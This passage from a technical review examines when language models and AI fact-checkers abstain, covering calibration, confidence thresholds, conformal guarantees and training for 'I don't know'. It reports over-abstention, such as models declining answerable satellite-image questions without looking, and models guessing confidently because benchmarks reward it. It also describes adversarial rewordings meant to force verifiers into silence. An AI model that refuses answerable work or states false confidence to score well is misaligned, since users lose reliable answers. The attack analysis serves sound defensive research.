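To separate the effect of their search from the effect of adding any words at all, Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random words about uncertainty to the model's general instructions. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered average confidence by only 0.3 points but changed 45.2% of the right answers. Words found by the search lowered confidence by 10.3 points and changed 55.9%. Even randomly chosen words can therefore change many of this model's answers, but a large drop in confidence takes a deliberate search.

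Stated confidence also stays high when it should fall. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered accuracy on a sentiment task, but average confidence dropped by no more than 5%. Another test removed the words of each question one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A model that remains highly confident with so little of the question left is badly calibrated, and this failure can occur without an adversarial search.

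Obadinma and Zhu tested several existing defences on Llama 3 8B, using added phrases that look like natural text:

- *Paraphrasing the prompt* changed the model's confidence on 34% to 92% of prompts that contained no attack. In one setting it raised average confidence by 24.8 points.
- *SmoothLLM*, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the responses, changed confidence on 72% to 100% of harmless prompts.
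- *Filters* that look for unusual or unsafe text missed most of the attacks in most settings.

The first two figures count any change in the percentage. Paraphrasing and random changes are themselves small edits to the input, so they tend to cause the instability they are meant to remove.

All these attacks aimed to lower confidence, which would make a cautious system withhold correct answers. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence in false answers, which would be more dangerous for a fact-checker. They expect such attacks to be more limited because models already state high confidence. The models they tested are also old by late-2026 standards, and none had been fine-tuned for factuality, so the size of these effects in current verifiers is unknown.

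### Calibration on a different dataset

Temperature scaling fits one constant to one set of questions. Kumaran and colleagues took both their calibration and test questions from the SimpleQA dataset, so their results show that calibration carries over to new questions of the same kind, but not that it carries over to other datasets.

A change in difficulty is enough to break it. Suppose a developer calibrates Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and then uses it on AmbigQA. In the experiments by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, this model got 82.9% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 61.8% of those in AmbigQA. Assume that right answers have the same spread of confidence scores on both datasets, and that wrong answers do too, so that AUROC doesn't change. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given confidence is right are then multiplied by

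$$\frac{0.618 / 0.382}{0.829 / 0.171} \approx 0.33.$$

Answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on TriviaQA but only 75% of the time on AmbigQA. The confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on both datasets, but on AmbigQA they are too high. Correcting them would require labelled answers from AmbigQA.

The real error may be larger, because unclear questions also change the scores. If a model splits its probability equally among four valid answers, each gets 25%, although any of them would be right. When a question is ambiguous, the same model might give 95% to an answer that fits a reading the user didn't intend. A higher temperature would lower the 95%, but no temperature can raise four equal answers above 25% each. If developers use only clear questions to choose the threshold for abstaining, the system may withhold the valid answers and give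 the one that fits the wrong reading.

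## Choosing when to answer

A developer can control which of a model's answers people see without changing the model. The system shows an answer if confidence in it is high enough and otherwise responds "I don't know". Developers can also train the model to abstain by itself, but a separate rule is easier to inspect and change.

### The threshold rule

How high the confidence needs to be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one costs $\tau$, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

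$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau.$$

Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is greater than $\tau$.

With $\tau = 0.85$, a right answer adds 0.15 points to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85, so one error cancels almost six right answers. A model that is 90% sure Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris gains 0.05 points on average by saying so. At 80%, it would lose 0.05 on average and should abstain.

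Other point systems give the same threshold. One gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts $\tau/(1-\tau)$ points (5.67 here) for a wrong answer. Another gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.85 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

The rule works only if $p$ is accurate. If answers with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, as in the earlier example of moving from TriviaQA to AmbigQA, the system loses an average of 0.10 points per answer instead of gaining the predicted 0.05. The rule also allows only answering or staying silent. For a claim about the legal drinking age, a verifier with 50% confidence would stay silent, although asking which country the speaker means would be more useful.

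### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the same rule with $\tau = 0$, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this is a main reason why models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose models and training methods by benchmark scores that reward guessing. The paper is the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI preprint.

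Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below an answer that contains factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies the threshold rule to their figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at $\tau = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
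| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.15 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. With a prompt that ruled out abstaining, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison was due to abstaining rather than to less knowledge. At $\tau = 0.85$, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

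Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered all four scores, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question offered half credit for abstaining, the safeguard raised all four, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 on an equivalent scale where an error loses one point and abstaining earns nothing. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero on the corresponding scales for confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where an error loses 3 or 9 points.

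### Objections to the incentive argument

The reward for guessing can be very small. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, even a random guess gains something on a multiple-choice test, while a guess at an open question gains only if the model has some information about the answer. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a question with four options, but only about 0.003 on a question about someone's birthday. Models still invent birthdays, so invented answers probably have other causes too.

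It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two empirically. The SimpleQA comparison shows that ranking models by accuracy would favour o4-mini, but not that accuracy scores caused it to guess.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that better scoring can't help because a language model only continues text, cannot withhold an answer and has no internal sign that it lacks a fact. But "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini gave a non-answer to 63% of the questions. The claim about internal signs is hard to reconcile with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's token probabilities were a good guide to which of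 its answers were right. The threshold rule needs only a number that tracks correctness, whether or not that number amounts to self-knowledge. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose instead an external checker that blocks unsupported statements, based on their own earlier experiments.

Wei Xing, an academic writing for *The Conversation*, accepts that incentives matter but doubts that benchmarks are the main source of them. Xing argues that users want confident answers and that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes extra computation. If Xing is right, a company could improve its benchmarks and still have commercial reasons to release a model that guesses.

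In practice, models may ignore the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold also made the models abstain slightly less. On 40% of the questions, one model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

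These models had trouble even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right and they only had to decide whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure may be partly due to size. But two 32-billion-parameter models in Moon's study hardly responded to the threshold either. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is comparing its confidence with the threshold, and it is safer to apply the threshold outside the model.

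The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't cover ambiguous questions. The paper gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. It defines an error using only the question and the response, so this misunderstanding doesn't count as one. Someone using an open rubric that penalises wrong answers would still have to decide which reading was right.

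### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains needs two scores, because it can avoid every error by never answering. If it gives $C$ right answers and $E$ wrong ones to $N$ questions, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model never answers, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8% and a selective risk of 56.5%.

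The average score under the threshold rule follows from these two numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau)$$

The score is positive only if selective risk is below $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, a system that gets more than 15% of its answers wrong scores lower than one that never answers, and answering more questions at the same error rate lowers its score further.

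### Learning which answers to release

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of deciding when to answer, using Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Their baseline starts with P(True), the unchanged model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. It rescales this estimate using 500 TriviaQA questions and releases the answer if the result exceeds a threshold.

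The learned selector replaces that self-assessment with a trained prediction of whether an answer is right. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a small add-on to the same model learned to make this prediction from the 8,000 examples, given only the question and the answer. The answering model stayed the same, so the baseline and the selector chose from identical answers.

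The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model to say "IDK" itself. They tried four variants, with three training runs each. The table shows results on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. It combines thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
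|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Rescaled self-assessment | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

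On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions and made fewer errors per answer than the baseline, but these gains came at different thresholds. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector cut selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. Most of the rise in coverage came at 0.85, where the baseline answered only two of the 2,000 questions, both correctly, while the selector answered 20.9% with a selective risk of 11.3%.

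The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement, because using the same 8,000 examples only to rescale the original self-assessment left the score at 0.024. The selector learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779.

On NQ-Open, the selector also beat the baseline but did worse than always abstaining. At the 0.85 threshold, it answered 4.3% of the questions and got 33.8% of those wrong, more than twice the 15% that the threshold allows. It still ranked answers on NQ-Open fairly well (AUROC 0.787), but the conversion from scores to probabilities, which the researchers had fitted on TriviaQA, was inaccurate.

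Moon found the same problem with a threshold on rescaled self-assessment. The method scored worse than always abstaining, at a threshold of 0.75, when it was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA's questions about lesser-known subjects. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it abstained too often but still beat Moon's "I abstain" prompt at 0.5. A developer who can't get labels from the real inputs should therefore calibrate on harder questions than the system is likely to face.

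The NQ-Open result is less certain than it appears in the table, because grading required an exact match with a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses, with labels proposed by ChatGPT, and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting only the reviewed responses moved the selector's score to −0.004 (interval −0.015 to +0.006). The selector may be no worse than never answering on NQ-Open, but Terven and colleagues have no evidence that it is better.

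None of the changes to reinforcement learning brought a consistent gain, and the differences between variants changed direction from one training run to another. The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the best variant and by 2.2 points in a variant whose reward did not depend on the threshold.

The arithmetic of the training method suggests one reason. For each question, the method samples several responses and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every response is an answer, the learning signal is

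$$(c_i - \tau) - \text{average}_{j \neq i}(c_j - \tau) = c_i - \text{average}_{j \neq i}(c_j).$$

The threshold affects learning only when the group contains both answers and abstentions; otherwise it cancels out. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this caused the weak results. Their training runs were also small, with 504 questions each, so the results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning.

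### What a conformal guarantee covers

Scores like these describe past performance on a test set. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, provides a guarantee about the next question. The developer takes $n$ calibration questions with known answers and chooses the lowest confidence threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{E(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

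Here $E(\lambda)$ is the number of calibration questions that would get a wrong answer at that threshold, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept. With 499 questions and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers. The chance that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question is then no more than 5%, even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated.

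The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that it is no more likely than any of them to get a wrong answer. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling all the questions together would not change their joint probability. The added 1 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which the new question gets a wrong answer.

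As Terven and colleagues note, the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, while selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. At the 0.85 threshold, their selector answered 4.3% of NQ-Open questions, with a selective risk of 33.8%. It therefore answered about 1.5% of all questions incorrectly, which would easily meet a 5% limit.

An attacker breaks the assumption of exchangeability by choosing inputs after the developer has fixed the threshold. In the example, up to 24 of the 499 calibration questions still get a confident wrong answer. An attacker who finds what those questions have in common can submit only similar ones, and the error rate could then approach 100%. The search may not take long, since Leite and colleagues got most false FEVER claims past one verifier by trying 15 rewordings of each.

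Adding attacked claims to the calibration set helps only while new attacks resemble the old ones. Even without an attacker, ambiguous inputs can break the assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration set, since calibrating on clear questions guarantees nothing about accuracy on unclear ones.

The guarantee also doesn't constrain coverage. Abstaining never counts as an error, so a system still satisfies the guarantee if an attacker makes it abstain on every input.

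### Fact-checkers that can decline

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, built a fact-checker on GPT-5.4 that can search the web, look up scholarly papers and run code. After up to eight rounds, it returns *confirmed*, *refuted* or *uncertain*. The model decides when the evidence is too weak, with no numerical threshold. On 95 claims, 57 of them true, it returned *uncertain* for six and was right on 97.8% of the other 89.

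The same model with plain web search and no option to abstain was right on 93 of the 95 claims (97.9%) and wrong on two. Evidence Chain Evaluation was right on 87, wrong on two, and abstained on six, so abstaining brought no net reduction in errors on this test. Because plain search made the same number of errors and gave more right verdicts, it scores higher under the threshold rule for any value of $\tau$ below 1.

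Ninety-five claims are too few to show whether that would hold in general. Two errors in 89 verdicts are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 8%. If each system were tested on a separate sample, a study would need about 2,300 claims per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. The claims were also too easy to test abstention well, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% of them right without any tools. Five of the six deferred claims relied on ordinary web pages, which Yang takes as a sign of appropriate caution. But most of the other claims relied on web pages too, and the system assigned these source ratings itself.

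*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task with a smaller model. Its system checks claims spoken in a conversation, such as a traffic stop, against official rules. The language model restates the claim, picks one of five retrieved rules, quotes it and compares it with the claim. A program then turns that comparison into *supported*, *contradicted* or *not covered*. If retrieval finds no relevant rule, or the model cites none, the verdict is *not covered*.

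On 141 traffic-law claims, CLAIMGATE made five serious errors, in which it called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. The same model made 20 without retrieval, and 13 when it retrieved rules but gave the verdict directly. CLAIMGATE's caution also led it to return *not covered* for 23 claims that the rules settled. In 13 of those cases, retrieval had missed the relevant rule.

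The threshold rule shows when this caution is worthwhile. Showing the model ten rules instead of five made it more willing to give a verdict. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Rules shown | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | *Not covered* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 97 | 5 | 39 |
| Ten | 105 | 11 | 25 |

Ten rules give eight more right verdicts and six more wrong ones than five rules. If $\tau$ is the minimum reliability a user requires before acting on a verdict, five rules are better when $6\tau > 8(1-\tau)$, or when $\tau$ is above 0.57. A driver who would act only on advice that is at least 85% reliable should therefore prefer five rules, while someone using the system for training might prefer ten. The difference in serious errors could still be due to chance, and Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves.

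### When silence is what the attacker wants

Abstention protects people from wrong verdicts, but it also gives an attacker an easier goal. Someone who wants to discredit a true claim can lower the verifier's confidence until it abstains, instead of having to make it call the claim false. The same method can keep a false claim from being labelled *refuted*.

Some of the attacks described earlier made systems withhold a judgment. When Abdelnabi and Fritz hid the decisive evidence, most of the changed verdicts became *not enough information*, and replacing letters with digits made HiSS refuse to judge many claims. Any rewording that makes retrieval miss the relevant rule could stop a system like CLAIMGATE from answering.

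Suppose a verifier labels 100 claims *supported* with 92% confidence, and 92 of them are in fact true. With $\tau = 0.85$, it publishes all 100 verdicts. An attacker then rewords the true claims and lowers the verifier's confidence by 11 points on 38% of them, roughly what Obadinma and Zhu achieved against GPT-4o on ordinary questions. Confidence on 35 true claims falls to 81%, and the system withholds those verdicts:

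| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Withheld | Selective risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 92 | 8 | 0 | 8.0% | 7.00 |
| After the attack | 57 | 8 | 35 | 12.3% | 1.75 |

The attack removes three quarters of the system's value without causing any new wrong verdicts. Selective risk rises but stays under the 15% limit, so a developer monitoring only selective risk might not notice the attack. Coverage is the better warning sign because it falls from 100% to 65%.

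With a threshold of 85%, an 11-point drop in confidence suppresses only verdicts that started between 85% and 96%. The model would still give a verdict that started at 99%, and with a threshold of 50% the attack would have suppressed nothing. Raising the threshold to guard against wrong verdicts can therefore make it easier for an attacker to stop the model from answering.

One response is to deduct $s$ points for each claim left without a verdict. The system should then answer whenever $p - \tau > -s$, which lowers the threshold to $\tau - s$. With $s = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.80 and all 35 claims keep their verdicts. But the lower threshold applies to every claim, including those that warrant only 81% confidence from the verifier.

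The more common reply is that a person should check whatever the system withholds. Suppose that the reviewer is always right and that each review costs $r$ points. A review is then worth $1 - \tau - r$, so the system should publish its own verdict only if

$$p - \tau > 1 - \tau - r, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 1 - r.$$

With $r = 0.10$, the system publishes verdicts above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a reviewer. The 35 true claims would get correct verdicts, but later and at a higher cost.

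Human review helps only while reviewers can keep up. Yang warns that abstention can shift work to human reviewers, and an attacker can deliberately overload them. If each claim takes nine minutes, the time a professional needs to check a short biography, the 35 claims take more than five hours. A program can produce thousands of rewordings in that time. As the queue grows, delays add to the effective burden of each review. Once $r$ reaches 0.15 in this example, sending a claim to review is no better than leaving it unanswered.

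Reviewers could save time by grouping rewordings of the same claim, deciding each group once, and starting with the most widely seen claims. Grouping has to preserve meaning, or a verdict on "Yo-Yo Ma was born in France" could be applied to "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon". Reviewed claims would also provide fresh calibration data from the inputs that attackers actually send. Neither Yang nor Forcha and colleagues tested their systems against someone trying to stop them from answering, so it is unknown how much review either would need under attack.

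## Training models to abstain

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" itself, instead of using a threshold to filter its answers. The main danger is over-abstention, where the model withholds answers it would have got right.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, compares the model's answer to each training question with the correct one. It then trains the model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the model adds these phrases to new answers, and a program can discard the unsure ones. A variant that trains the model to refuse instead of answering refused unanswerable questions very often, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely did.

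The main version still trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong. This is a flaw because Gekhman and colleagues linked training on such unknown facts to hallucination.

*ConfQA* (2025), from researchers at Meta, leaves those answers out. Its training set has 3,000 simple questions about entries in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 70B trains on the correct answer to each question it gets right and on "I am unsure about the answer" for the rest. Each training question includes an instruction to answer only if confident. The table shows results with and without that instruction at test time, along with the researchers' rerun of R-Tuning. CRAG is a benchmark that mixes simple questions with ones that need reasoning.

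| Model | DBpedia right | DBpedia wrong | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | CRAG right | CRAG wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 35.9% | 58.7% | 25.7% |
| Original, with instruction | 47.0% | 26.2% | 16.8% | 35.2% | 57.5% | 20.2% |
| R-Tuning | 24.5% | 7.7% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| ConfQA | 49.9% | 17.5% | 17.3% | 26.8% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| ConfQA, with instruction | 31.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 39.4% | 4.4% |

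The reported drop in errors from 20–40% to under 5% occurs only with the added instruction, and even then the error rate on DBpedia stays slightly above 5%. The instruction does little for the original model, and the trained model still makes most of the errors when the instruction is left out at test time. Since the training questions all contained the instruction, the model may have learned to be cautious mainly when it sees that sentence.

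Abstaining removes many right answers along with the wrong ones. On DBpedia, the model with the instruction gives 20.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 20.5 fewer right ones. On SimpleQA, it leaves 93.1% of questions unanswered and loses three quarters of its right answers.

The choice of training questions also affects how often the model answers. When the researchers replaced the DBpedia training questions with exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the model answered only about one DBpedia question in ten. They suggest that a broad mix of tasks lowers the model's confidence in general.

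Over-abstention does less harm if "I am unsure" starts a web search. On CRAG, a system that searched only when the model was unsure or the answer changes over time answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 61.1% for one that always searched. It also cut the median waiting time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. On SimpleQA it saved little time, because nearly every question led to a search.

### Cutting or flagging uncertain claims

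Refusing a whole request is wasteful when only part of the answer is doubtful. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, work on single claims instead. Their method, UNIT, measures how uncertain the model is about each claim in a set of human-written answers. For each word position $t$ in a claim, it looks at the likeliest alternatives and adds up the probability of those that keep the meaning ($S_t$) and those that contradict it ($D_t$):

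$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_t \frac{S_t}{S_t + D_t}$$

Suppose that after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" the model gives 60% to "Paris", 20% to "Lyon" and 20% to "1955". The year begins a different kind of statement, so the ratio excludes it and is $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. If the model is certain about the other words, the claim's uncertainty is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

The researchers treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar. One version of UNIT deletes these claims from the training answers. Another keeps them but ends each answer with a list of the claims the model is unsure about.

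Deleting claims made models more truthful in every setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on long answers from seven specialist fields, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5%. Its answers also became less informative, as judged by GPT-4o, which was told to compare them with a baseline model's answers and ignore whether they were true. The score fell from 15.6 to 10.0, where 50 would mean a tie. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B gained less truthfulness, but its answers became more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons, so deleting claims doesn't always make answers less informative.

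Flagging kept the answers as informative as before, but the flags separated true claims from false ones with a balanced accuracy of only about 50% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The models had partly learned what the researchers taught them, since their balanced accuracy at picking out claims with high measured uncertainty was 57% to 72%. The main problem was that measured uncertainty is a poor guide to which claims are false. Even with the best possible cut-off, it rarely got above 65% at finding them. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would therefore miss many errors and check many true claims unnecessarily.

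### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so "I don't know" is no better than an error. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give abstentions 0 points instead. As in the experiments by Terven and colleagues, the training signal for response $i$ compares its reward with those of a group of responses to the same question:

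$$\text{signal}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A positive signal makes a response more likely in future. The table works this out for two groups of eight responses, each with two abstentions:

| Group | Reward | Signal for a right answer | Signal for "I don't know" | Signal for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 wrong | Two-way | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
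| | Three-way | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong | Two-way | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Three-way | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

Training with the three-way reward encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it otherwise, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They also ran their own version of R-Tuning, which trains the model to say "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

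| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Per 100 questions, models trained with the three-way reward give about six to eight fewer right answers than those trained with the two-way reward, but also 43 fewer wrong answers without documents and 29 fewer with them. ConfQA loses far more right answers for each wrong answer it removes.

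This training works less well on hard questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, it cut the share that Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly without documents from 7.9% to 3.6%. The trained model answered another 5.3% incorrectly and left the rest unanswered. Its answers were wrong more often than right, although the reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning, but their thresholds were stricter and their training runs small.

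### Six reasons to abstain

The results so far mostly concern facts that a model doesn't know. A model that has learned to admit ignorance may still answer a question that has no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sorted into six situations. The examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the benchmark:

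| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "Is there life on other planets?" |
| False premise | "Why did Yo-Yo Ma give up the cello for the flute?" |
| Stale information | "Who won the election last week?" |
| Subjective | "Is the cello more beautiful than the violin?" |
| Underspecified context | A maths problem that leaves out a price |
| Underspecified intent | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" |

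The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and several sizes of Llama. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A caveat or a request for clarification counts as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did no better on average, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters scored almost the same.

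A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which responses were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it makes the same mistakes with every model, differences between models will tend to look smaller than they are. For example, if it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, a true gap of 20 points between two models would be measured as about 15. However, the researchers checked the judge only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it could be less accurate on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

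### What training does to abstention

To see how training affects abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention recall in most situations, but when the context was underspecified, recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning and ended below that of the base model. The training data probably contained few problems with missing details. The last stage, which rewards the model for solving maths problems correctly and following precise instructions, lowered recall again.

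That last result suggested that training for reasoning might reduce abstention in general. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one maths dataset and less often on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed results.

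Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but later work supports it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models from six families. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all were told that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary models were generally better at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who tried a small sample of the same questions.

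The likely cause is the reward rather than reasoning itself. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards a model for identifying an unanswerable one. Filtering creates the same problem for verifiers by removing ambiguous claims from their training data.

### Signs of both failures in current models

Nobody seems to have rerun AbstentionBench on the strongest models of late 2026. In narrower tests, some recent models abstain too rarely and others too often.

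*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that can process images on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with a picture. The models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that mentioned an object missing from the picture, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4 abstained less when its reasoning effort was raised, as did the older model s1.1.

*FinCutBench* (2026) shows the opposite behaviour. The test has 1,800 financial questions about January to September 2026, each with four options. When the researchers also allowed "I don't know", the models used it heavily:

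| Model | Right when it must answer | Says "I don't know" when allowed | Right among the answers it then gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8% of all questions correctly without the option to abstain, but only 3.5% with it. Whether it abstained too often depends on how reliable the user needs its answers to be. Under the threshold rule, its abstentions benefit users who need answers to be more than about 52% reliable.

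*EarthRecord* (2026), a test with satellite images, gives clearer evidence of over-abstention. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs when the images could not settle the question. But on answerable questions about what an image shows, GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%. They usually stopped after two or three steps, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions every time. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, which shows that the 12 were answerable and that GPT-6 Astra had stopped without looking properly.

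*FinCutBench* and *EarthRecord* both listed abstention as a response option. This may explain part of the contrast with the robot test, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Instructions, rewards and a single example

The simplest way to make a model abstain more often is to instruct it to. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a general instruction that describes when a model should not answer. The instruction raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. They doubt that it improves a model's grasp of uncertainty.

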